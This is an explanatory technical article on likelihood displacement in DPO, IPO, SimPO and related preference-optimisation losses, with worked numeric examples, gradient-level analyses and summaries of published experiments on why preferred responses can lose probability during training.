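# Likelihood displacement in DPO, IPO, KTO and other preference-optimisation losses

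## What likelihood displacement is and how it is measured

Likelihood displacement is a side effect of preference optimisation, the stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between answers. The model becomes less likely to write the preferred answers, even though the training loss falls as intended. The effect is best known from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to human judgements and then train the language model by reinforcement learning to score well on it. DPO skips the reward model and trains on the judgements directly. Other researchers have since published many variants, including IPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO, some of them specifically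 to stop the preferred answers from losing probability. The variants differ in whether any part of the loss depends on the preferred answer's absolute probability, and this does much to determine which of them share the problem.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, one of which a human rater or a strong language model has judged better. The better one is the preferred response, $y_w$, and the other is the rejected response, $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winner and loser). In the TL;DR dataset, for example, the prompt is a Reddit post and the responses are summaries of it. The responses may come from the model about to be trained, in which case the data are on-policy, or from humans and other models.

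A language model assigns a probability to a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of these numbers, and its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

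Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The ordinary language-modelling loss is the negative of this quantity averaged over the tokens, whereas DPO uses the sum, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. The sum quickly becomes very negative as responses get longer. A response of 40 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.29, has a log-probability of −50 nats (the nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), or a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²².

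DPO also needs a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it stood when preference training began, and it serves as the yardstick for how far the trained model has moved. It comes from RLHF, where the objective rewards good answers and charges a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution of that problem, which ties the reward of a response to the probability that the best possible model would give it:

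$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute the normalising term $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, needs only the difference of the two rewards: the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. So $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss:

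$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w-\rho_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\ \text{ for } i=w,l$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The log-ratios $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses under the trained model minus their log-probabilities under the reference. A response's implicit reward is its log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$, and the margin is $\rho_w - \rho_l$. The loss for a pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\cdot\text{margin})$, which does not change if the same number is added to both log-ratios.

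### One pair in numbers

In this example, $\beta=0.1$ and the starting model, which is also the reference, gives the two responses in a pair log-probabilities of −50 and −52. Two hypothetical training runs end as follows.

| | Start | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred | −50 | −60 | −40 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −52 | −82 | −62 |
| Log-ratio, preferred | 0 | −10 | +10 |
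| Log-ratio, rejected | 0 | −30 | −10 |
| Margin | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

The preferred response has become about 22,000 times more probable in run B and about 22,000 times less probable in run A, yet the loss is identical. The margin and the "reward accuracy" (the share of pairs with a positive margin), which practitioners also commonly watch, are identical too. Practitioners can distinguish the two runs only by plotting the preferred response's own log-probability or its log-ratio.

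Most people expected run B. The DPO paper describes the gradient as "intuitively" raising the likelihood of preferred completions and lowering that of dispreferred ones. Its introduction states more carefully that the update raises the *relative* log-probability of the preferred response, which is true of both runs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly states that the loss decreases when the shift of the chosen response exceeds the shift of the rejected one. Shifts of −10 for the chosen response and −30 for the rejected one meet this condition.

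### First reports and the name

In early 2024 several groups found that real training runs often look like run A. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) credits the observation to Pal and colleagues, who proposed the variant DPOP in response. It also shows the effect in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, trained on TL;DR, where both implicit rewards declined while the gap between them widened. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports on 7-billion-parameter models trained on data that included maths, code and logic problems. The reward of the preferred responses fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive under two other losses, KTO and NCA. A 70-billion-parameter DPO run in the same paper failed because the rewards fell towards minus infinity. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues,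 2024) also found the effect in a large model, with log-probabilities falling when plain DPO was applied to Llama-2-70B-Chat on grade-school maths problems. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2024) is another early report. The phenomenon went by several names until *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) called it likelihood displacement, a name that has largely stuck. There is still no single agreed explanation, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists five proposed causes.

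### The definition

Razin and colleagues compare the model before preference training, $\pi_{\text{init}}$, with the model after it, $\pi_{\text{fin}}$. Provided that training has reduced the loss, likelihood displacement has occurred if

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\text{fin}}(y_w\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\text{init}}(y_w\mid x)$$

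Under this definition, the mean log-probability of the preferred responses is lower at the end of training than at the start. The definition for a single pair compares the log-probability of its preferred response at the same two points. The condition on the loss excludes runs in which training has broken down.

Displacement is measured relative to the model's probabilities just before preference training. Many developers first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model to imitate good responses, often the preferred responses from the same dataset. In that case, SFT has already raised the probability of the preferred responses, so even after displacement they may still be more probable than they were before SFT.

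Razin and colleagues' definition does not mention the rejected response, but some other papers include it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the term to a fall in the probabilities of both responses. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, use "probability displacement" to mean that both probabilities approach zero. For a single pair under DPO, the 2025 usage is nearly equivalent to Razin and colleagues' definition, because if the preferred response's log-probability has fallen below its starting value and the loss has still improved, the rejected response's log-probability must have fallen further. Approaching zero is a stronger condition. A mean drop of one nat counts as displacement for Razin and colleagues, but a response that loses one nat keeps 37%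 of its original probability.

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so any probability that the two responses in a pair together lose goes to other responses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. They demonstrated both with prompts that each contained a statement the model had to agree or disagree with in one token. After a round of SFT, they trained the model with DPO on a single such prompt. In a benign case, Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", but the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs, and the notable gains went to variants such as "yes" in lowercase or with a leading space. In a catastrophic case, OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never",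 but the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 and the responses that gained included "Yes".

It is easy to see where the probability has gone when each response is a single token, but much harder with responses of ordinary length, as Razin and colleagues concede. They infer from DPO's good record in general instruction-following that displacement there may often be benign. In their experiment on refusing unsafe prompts, however, it made the model refuse far less often. The log-probabilities of the preferred responses are equally low in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell whether displacement is benign, and someone has to look at what the model writes in place of those responses.

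### Why measurements are hard to compare

Studies of different losses often report different quantities under the same heading, and some of the choices can turn a fall into a rise.

Some papers plot log-probabilities, and others plot log-ratios or implicit rewards. Pang and colleagues plot the log-probability of whole sequences, while Pipano and colleagues use log-ratios. The choice makes little difference as long as the reference is the starting model, because each log-ratio then starts at zero and equals the change in log-probability since the start of training. DPO training logs usually contain a curve for the "chosen reward", which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the preferred responses. If the curve is below zero, those responses have become less probable than they were at the start. In run A the chosen reward is −1, and dividing by $\beta$ gives the drop of 10 nats. At $\beta=0.01$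 the same reward would mean a drop of 100 nats, so comparing runs with different $\beta$ requires this division. The logged value is usually a mean over the current batch of pairs, which is a noisy estimate of the dataset mean in the definition.

The test fails if the reference is not the starting model, because the curve then does not begin at zero. Training in several rounds has a milder version of this problem. Pang and colleagues use the model from the previous round as the new reference, so the implicit reward restarts from zero each round, and the last round's log does not show any probability lost earlier.

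For losses without a reference model, the sign of the chosen reward does not show whether the preferred response has become more or less likely. SimPO defines the reward as $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token, which is negative throughout training because the log of any probability below one is negative. If the preferred response in the example has 40 tokens and $\beta$ is 2, its SimPO reward starts at −2.5, then falls to −3 by the end of run A or rises to −2 by the end of run B. To detect the change, one has to compare the reward with its initial value.

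SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens where DPO sums them, so the two also weight responses differently. Suppose a dataset holds two preferred responses, one of 400 tokens that loses 20 nats and one of 10 tokens that gains 2. The mean summed log-probability falls by 9 nats, which is displacement by the definition above, but the mean per-token log-probability rises by 0.075 nats. The measures disagree because long responses dominate the sum, while the per-token average gives each response equal weight regardless of length.

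The mean also depends on which pairs it includes. Pipano and colleagues compute log-ratios for all the training pairs at several checkpoints of a four-epoch run, so by the later checkpoints the model has seen each pair more than once. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama 3-8B before and after DPO on test pairs from UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-judged responses, and finds that the mean log-probability of the preferred responses falls there too. Results on held-out pairs are closer to what a user would notice, because they show whether the change carries over from the responses the loss acts on directly to ones the model has never trained on.

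The last choice is whether to measure the change over the whole run or the largest drop during it. The definition compares the final value with the initial one, but the single-token figures above (such as 0.99 to 0.03) are the largest decreases at any time during training, and the run may not have ended there. If a log-probability rises from −50 to −44, falls to −51 and recovers to −48, it has gained 2 nats over the run, but its largest drop is 7 nats, from −44 to −51. The single-token figures are also plain probabilities, which are suitable for one token but not for a response whose probability starts at 10⁻²².

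## Why DPO can lower the probability of the response it prefers

The DPO loss depends on a pair only through the margin, so adding the same number $c$ to both log-ratios leaves it unchanged, as in runs A and B, where $c=20$. Every other margin-based loss has the same invariance. Razin and colleagues write these losses as $\ell\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$, where $\ell$ is a convex function that decreases at the start of training. The reference model's log-probabilities are constant during training, so they become part of $\ell$. IPO, SLiC, REBEL and GPO also have this form. The loss doesn't determine $c$, which depends on the data and on how the model's parameters link the two responses' probabilities.

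### What the loss permits

Suppose a model minimises the DPO loss. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that it still does if, for one prompt, we multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data by the same factor below 1 and give the freed probability to any responses outside the data. For example, if the data contains two responses with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, a factor of 0.01 reduces them to 0.003 and 0.001. Their ratio is still 3, and the remaining 0.996 can go to good answers or to gibberish without affecting the loss.

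The RLHF objective behind DPO does not leave this common factor free, because its reward and drift penalty apply to every response the model might write. DPO evaluates the model only on the responses in the data, so it shares RLHF's optimum but also has many others. If the data covered every possible response, the common factor would be fixed because probabilities must sum to one, but real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

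Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) describe a more extreme case in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. Most preference datasets contain a single judgement per pair, so no second rater disagrees, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The loss approaches zero if the rejected response loses probability fast enough, almost regardless of what happens to the preferred one. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred response in the earlier example drops from −50 to −150 nats and that of the rejected one from −52 to −252. The margin is then 100, and at $\beta=0.1$ the loss is about 0.00005, although the preferred response has lost 100 nats. The near-optimal models include some, called degenerate optima, that put almost all their probability on responses that appear nowhere in the training data.

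The loss has degenerate optima, so it does not rule out displacement. But run B reaches an equally low loss by raising the probability of the preferred response, so whether training moves towards the degenerate optima depends on the gradients.

### The condition for a single pair

Write $g_w$ for the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ with respect to the model's parameters, and $g_l$ for the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. The vector $g_w$ points in the direction that raises the preferred response's log-probability fastest, and its length measures how fast. For one pair and very small steps, gradient descent on a margin-based loss moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$. A log-probability then changes at a rate equal to the inner product of its own gradient with this movement:

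$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{preferred:}\quad & g_w\cdot(g_w-g_l)=\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\\
\text{rejected:}\quad & g_l\cdot(g_w-g_l)=g_w\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\\
\text{margin:}\quad & \lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2
\end{aligned}
$$

The margin's rate is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. The preferred response's rate can be, and the response loses probability whenever

$$g_w\cdot g_l>\lVert g_w\rVert^2$$

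If the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability has length 1, that of the rejected response's has length 2, and their inner product is 1.6, then the preferred log-probability changes at a rate of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the rejected one at 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. Both fall, but the margin between them grows at a rate of 1.8. The two gradients point in similar directions (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8), so the part of the update that suppresses the rejected response also lowers the preferred log-probability at a rate of 1.6, which outweighs the increase of 1 from the part that supports the preferred response.

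The condition can hold only if the rejected response has the longer gradient, because the inner product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. Similar directions alone are therefore not enough. If the lengths are swapped and the inner product stays at 1.6, both responses gain probability, the preferred one at a rate of 2.4 and the rejected one at 0.6. The margin still grows at 1.8.

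These rates leave out a positive factor, the slope of the loss, which multiplies all three equally. For DPO it is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\cdot\text{margin})$. At $\beta=0.1$ it starts at 0.05, so the actual initial rates are −0.03, −0.12 and +0.09. By a margin of 20 it has shrunk to about 0.012. Changing $\beta$, or replacing DPO with another margin-based loss, changes this factor. For the same parameters, as long as the factor stays positive, this cannot change whether the preferred response's probability rises or falls. It can change how far training goes before the updates become small.

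The condition applies to a single moment in training, and the gradients change as the model changes. A response can therefore gain probability early in a run and lose it later.

### What makes the gradients similar

Razin and colleagues trace the inner product to the last layer of the model. A language model turns the prompt and the tokens so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding $W_z$. The inner product $W_z\cdot h$ is the token's logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. To make the analysis tractable, the researchers treat each hidden embedding as a parameter that training can change directly. This is a considerable simplification, because the hidden embeddings in a real model come from many shared layers.

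Consider one pair whose responses are single tokens, and let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be their current probabilities. Apart from the slope of the loss, the preferred token's log-probability changes at the rate

$$(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\,\lVert h\rVert^2+(W_w-\overline W)\cdot(W_w-W_l)$$

where $\overline W$ is the average unembedding of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The term with $\lVert h\rVert^2$ comes from updating the unembeddings and is never negative. The other comes from moving the hidden embedding along $W_w-W_l$, and it can be negative and large enough to outweigh the rest.

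A toy model with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors shows how DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response. The preferred token is "No", the rejected token is "Never", and the hidden embedding is (−0.805, 0.86).

| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Rate of change of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (2, 2) | 0.50 | −2.0 |
| Never (rejected) | (4, 2) | 0.10 | −8.7 |
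| Yes | (−2, −2) | 0.40 | +4.6 |

"Never" lies further out in the negative direction than "No", so the vector from "Never" to "No" points towards "Yes". Training moves the hidden embedding in that direction. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. If the hidden embedding stayed fixed, only the term with $\lVert h\rVert^2$ would remain, and "No" would rise at a rate of about 0.8.

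In Razin and colleagues' general result for single tokens, the preferred token does worse the larger this quantity is:

$$W_w\cdot W_l+\sum_{z\neq w,l}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\;W_z\cdot(W_w-W_l)$$

The product $W_w\cdot W_l$ measures how similar the two responses are. The sum measures how well other likely tokens line up with the difference between them. That alignment also determines which tokens gain most, because token $z$ rises in proportion to $W_z\cdot(W_w-W_l)$, apart from an amount common to all tokens. The researchers split $W_w-W_l$ into a part along $W_w$ and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part was larger for every model and token pair they checked. Since unembeddings tend to encode meaning, much of the movement is unrelated to the meaning of the preferred token, which helps explain why the gains can go to a token with the opposite meaning.

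Responses of ordinary length add a dependence on hidden embeddings at every position. Besides the effect of the unembeddings at the first token where the two responses differ, the preferred response falls faster the larger this quantity is:

$$\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\;h^w_k\cdot h^l_{k'}\;-\;\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\;h^w_k\cdot h^w_{k'}$$

Here $h^w_k$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h^l_{k'}$ is its counterpart for the rejected response. Each coefficient $\alpha$ compares the model's prediction errors at two positions and is positive if the errors are similar. Across three models and two datasets, an average of more than 69% of the coefficients were positive.

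Razin and colleagues then set all the coefficients to one, which is crude given that up to three in ten are negative. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h^w_k\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_{k'=1}^{|y_l|}h^l_{k'}\Big)-\Big\lVert\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h^w_k\Big\rVert^2$$

The score has the same form as the single-pair condition, an inner product minus the squared length of the preferred response's vector, but it uses summed hidden embeddings instead of gradients. In the two-gradient example, this difference is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. Because the score omits the dropped coefficients, zero is not the exact point at which the preferred response's probability switches between rising and falling, so the score is used to rank pairs.

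The score also depends heavily on response length. Hidden embeddings in current models mostly point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings from different responses were positive. If all the embeddings were the same unit vector, a pair with a 10-token preferred response and a 20-token rejected response would score 10 × 20 − 10² = 100. With the lengths swapped, it would score 20 × 10 − 20² = −200. A length-normalised version of the score, which replaces the sums of embeddings with averages, would give zero in both cases. Razin and colleagues used that version to filter safety data.

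### The same loss on different pairs

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues computed it for 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback. This requires only one forward pass over the data. They selected five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the score. They trained the model with DPO separately on each subset for one epoch at $\beta=0.1$ (16 updates at a batch size of 32) and measured the change in the mean log-probability of that subset's preferred responses.

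For both Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by change in log-probability. The preferred responses in high-scoring pairs became much less likely, while those in low-scoring pairs became more likely. The loss function, starting model and number of updates were the same throughout, so the pairs alone determined whether the preferred responses rose or fell in probability. The same pattern appeared on AlpacaFarm, a set of human-judged pairs, where the experiments also included OLMo-1B and were repeated with IPO instead of DPO.

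The researchers compared the CHES score with two simpler measures of similarity: edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, scaled for length, and the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. Pal and colleagues had shown in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement, but neither measure predicted it here. When the researchers selected subsets by these measures, the probability of the preferred responses rose in nearly all of them and fell only slightly in the rest. Two responses can share most of their wording without having a high CHES score.

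The experiment is good evidence that the score identifies the pairs responsible, but it is less clear evidence of why they are responsible. It used the version of the score without length normalisation, and the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring examples, so relative length varied along with similarity. A longer rejected response may well have a longer gradient, which the single-pair condition requires, so length could be part of the mechanism. The runs were also too short to show how far the log-probabilities would have moved over a full training run.

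### How pairs affect one another

Another explanation is that the updates from different pairs interact. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* derives a rule that a response gains probability in one gradient step if it wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the current model predicts. A preferred response that appears in only one pair should therefore gain probability, because it has won all its comparisons and the model always predicts less than certainty (50% at the start, when the margin is zero). In an experiment with a single pair, the preferred response did gain probability after one step, as did a response with a similar meaning. But when the researchers took one step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses lost probability. They attribute this partly to correlations in meaning, which cause the update for one response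 to change the probabilities of others.

The rule is simple because its formula contains only the response's own squared gradient. In the two-gradient example, it keeps the 1 and drops the 1.6. The dropped term also exists within a single pair, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement when they trained on one prompt with one-token answers. They saw it in an 8-billion-parameter model with only one example to learn, which counts against the explanation by Tajwar and colleagues, who attributed displacement to multiple training examples and limited model capacity. The timing of the falls helps reconcile the two sets of experiments. In most of the single-prompt runs, the preferred token was among the three largest gainers over the first five updates, and the large falls came later, so an experiment that stops after one step would miss them.

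Additional pairs can still make displacement worse. For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues calculate the effect of another pair, with prompt $\tilde x$ and responses $\tilde y_w$ and $\tilde y_l$, on the preferred token $y_w$ of prompt $x$. The effect is proportional to $(h_x\cdot h_{\tilde x})\,\alpha$, with

$$\alpha=\mathbb 1[y_w=\tilde y_w]-\mathbb 1[y_w=\tilde y_l]+\pi_\theta(\tilde y_l\mid x)-\pi_\theta(\tilde y_w\mid x)$$

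where $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Unsurprisingly, $\alpha$ is negative if the other pair rejects the very token that this one prefers. But it can be negative without any such conflict. Suppose the preferred answer to a prompt is "No", and the model currently gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2 and "Maybe" 0.05 on that prompt. Another prompt in the dataset teaches the model to prefer "Yes" to "Maybe". Then $\alpha$ is 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15. If the two prompts have similar hidden embeddings, the lesson carries over, "Yes" gains on both prompts, and "No" loses. In the set of agree-or-disagree prompts that the researchers checked, every inner product between prompts was positive in all three models.

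### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) proposed an explanation based on the rejected response. When training lowers a token's probability, the freed probability goes mainly to whichever token is already the most likely, and other tokens can become less likely along with the rejected one. They called this the squeezing effect, and the paper's abstract offers it as the reason why running DPO for too long on off-policy data makes even the desired outputs less likely.

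The effect follows from the softmax function. A gradient step on the logits that lowers the rejected token's log-probability raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability, so the logits of likely tokens rise most. The table shows a step of size 1 with four tokens. The middle column of results applies only the update that lowers the rejected token's log-probability, while the last column also applies the update that raises the preferred token's, as DPO does.

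| Token | Before | Rejected token pushed down | Full DPO step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Preferred | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Another token | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Rejected | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On its own, the push against the rejected token squeezes the preferred token's probability from 0.20 to 0.16. The push in favour of the preferred token cancels this squeezing by lowering every other token's logit in proportion to its probability. The two pushes sum to +1 on the preferred logit, −1 on the rejected logit and zero on the others, so the preferred token's probability rises to 0.41.

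Razin and colleagues prove that, with one pair of single-token responses, DPO cannot lower the preferred token's log-probability in a linear model, where training changes the unembeddings but the hidden embedding stays fixed. The log-probability changes at a rate proportional to $(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\lVert h\rVert^2$, which cannot be negative. Ren and Sutherland had analysed the squeezing effect in this same linear setting, so squeezing alone cannot account for displacement there, and the hidden embeddings must also change for it to occur.

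However, the proof covers only one pair. The influence between prompts described above passes through the shared unembeddings, so it persists when the hidden embeddings are fixed. Enough of it can outweigh the effect of a prompt's own pair. Squeezing may therefore contribute to displacement in ordinary training with thousands of pairs, even though it is not a complete explanation.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) builds on this idea for models that process images and text. It attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but its slope often stays large enough to keep pushing the rejected response down. For example, at a margin of 20 and $\beta=0.1$, the slope is still about a quarter of its initial value. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025),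 extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and defines a score that can identify harmful tokens before an update.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon. It attributes this phenomenon to the updates against rejected responses, which increase the model's prediction errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and proposes an optimiser that penalises such curvature. Displacement is an observed fall in the preferred response's probability and squeezing is one proposed mechanism for it, so treating the terms as synonyms obscures the disagreement with Razin and colleagues. An explanation based on the updates against rejected responses also has to show that the updates in favour of preferred responses do not cancel their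 effect.

### Why the average log-ratio must fall

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues gave a different kind of argument in *From r to Q*, one that does not depend on gradients or on the choice of loss. Draw responses from the reference model and average their log-ratios under the trained model. By definition, the result is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0$$

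The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so the average log-ratio starts at zero and becomes negative once training changes the model's distribution over responses. This holds for any loss, including DPO and KTO.

The identity applies to samples from the reference model, so whether it forces the probability of preferred responses down depends on how closely they resemble those samples. If SFT has taught the reference model to imitate the preferred responses very well, they are roughly samples from it, and new preferred responses of the same kind must lose probability on average. This fits the suggestion by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues that the SFT stage before DPO is responsible for the fall. The preferred responses in the training set can still gain probability, because a model can memorise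 them even as the average over fresh samples falls.

With on-policy data, both responses in a pair come from the reference model, and the identity applies to the two groups together. Let $\bar\rho_w$ and $\bar\rho_l$ be the mean log-ratios of preferred and rejected responses over many fresh pairs, and $M$ the mean margin. Their sum is $-2\,\text{KL}$ and their difference is $M$, so

$$\bar\rho_w=\tfrac12 M-\text{KL}$$

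With a mean margin of 20 nats and a KL divergence of 4, the log-probability of the preferred responses rises by 6 nats on average. With the same margin and a divergence of 15, it falls by 5. By this argument, the average log-probability of the preferred and rejected responses taken together must fall, but the average for the preferred responses falls only if the divergence exceeds half the margin.

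Razin and colleagues repeated their single-prompt experiment on base models that had not gone through SFT, and preferred tokens still lost probability. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.94 to 0.10 when the rejected token was "No". Displacement therefore does not require an SFT stage. The KL argument also cannot explain why subsets with different CHES scores moved in opposite directions, because it does not refer to particular pairs.

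The timing also differs, because near the reference model the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the parameter change, while the preferred response's fall in the two-gradient example is roughly proportional to that change. On fresh on-policy pairs, the margin term therefore dominates at first, and the preferred responses become more likely on average, provided that the margin on those pairs is growing. They fall below their starting level only if the divergence later exceeds the margin term.

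## IPO and SimPO: losses with a target for the margin

The DPO loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. Several other losses set a target for the margin. IPO's target is a fixed number of nats, and its loss rises if the margin exceeds it. SimPO has a softer target, which applies to per-token log-probabilities. A target can limit how far training goes, and therefore how much probability the preferred response loses, but whether that response loses any still depends mostly on the preference pair.

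### Why IPO has a target

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO (identity preference optimisation) because, when the preferences in the data are unanimous, a model trained with DPO may drift too far from the reference and end up giving the same answer every time. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they argued that DPO loses an important source of regularisation by removing RLHF's separate reward model.

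Suppose many raters judge the same pair of responses, and a share $p$ of them choose the first. The margin that minimises the average DPO loss is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. For IPO it is $\frac{1}{\tau}(p-\frac12)$, where $\tau$ is IPO's counterpart of $\beta$.

| Share choosing the first response | Best margin under DPO, β = 0.1 | Best margin under IPO, τ = 0.1 |
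|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

Most datasets have one judgement per pair, so nearly every pair falls in the last row, even if one rater in five would have disagreed.

IPO's margin has a limit because its objective rewards the model for its win rate, the probability that a rater prefers its answer to one from a fixed distribution $\mu$:

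$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]-\tau\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A win rate cannot exceed one, whereas the implicit reward in DPO can grow until it swamps the KL penalty, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out. Azar and colleagues turned this objective into a loss on preference pairs:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\left[\Big(\rho_w-\rho_l-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\right]$$

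The target is 5 nats at $\tau=0.1$ and 50 nats at $\tau=0.01$. Some papers multiply the margin by $\tau$ and use a target of ½, which changes the size of the loss but not its minimum. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss in that form. It also reports that Azar and colleagues found that DPO could overfit where IPO did not on a synthetic bandit problem, in which a model only chooses among a few actions.

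### The target fixes the margin and leaves the level free

With a target margin of 5 nats, the IPO loss is zero if the preferred response's log-probability rises by 2.5 nats relative to the reference model and the rejected response's falls by 2.5. It is also zero if they fall by 100 and 105 nats. Azar and colleagues claimed that the loss always regularises the model towards the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) qualifies this claim, noting that the loss keeps the ratio of the two probabilities close to its value under the reference model but does not keep either probability close to its reference value.

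In the two-gradient example from the previous section, the preferred response loses a third of a nat for every nat of margin. If those rates stayed constant, the preferred response would lose about 1.7 nats and the rejected response about 6.7 with a target of 5 nats. With a target of 50 nats, they would lose about 16.7 and 66.7. The choice of $\tau$ therefore changes how far the preferred response's log-probability falls, but no value of $\tau$ makes it rise.

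IPO is not automatically gentler than DPO either, because at common settings DPO's slope shrinks well before IPO's does. At a margin of 20, the slope of the IPO loss with $\tau=0.01$ is still 60% of its initial value, while DPO's with $\beta=0.1$ is down to 24%. DPO's slope never reaches zero, but by a margin of 50 it is about 1% of its initial value.

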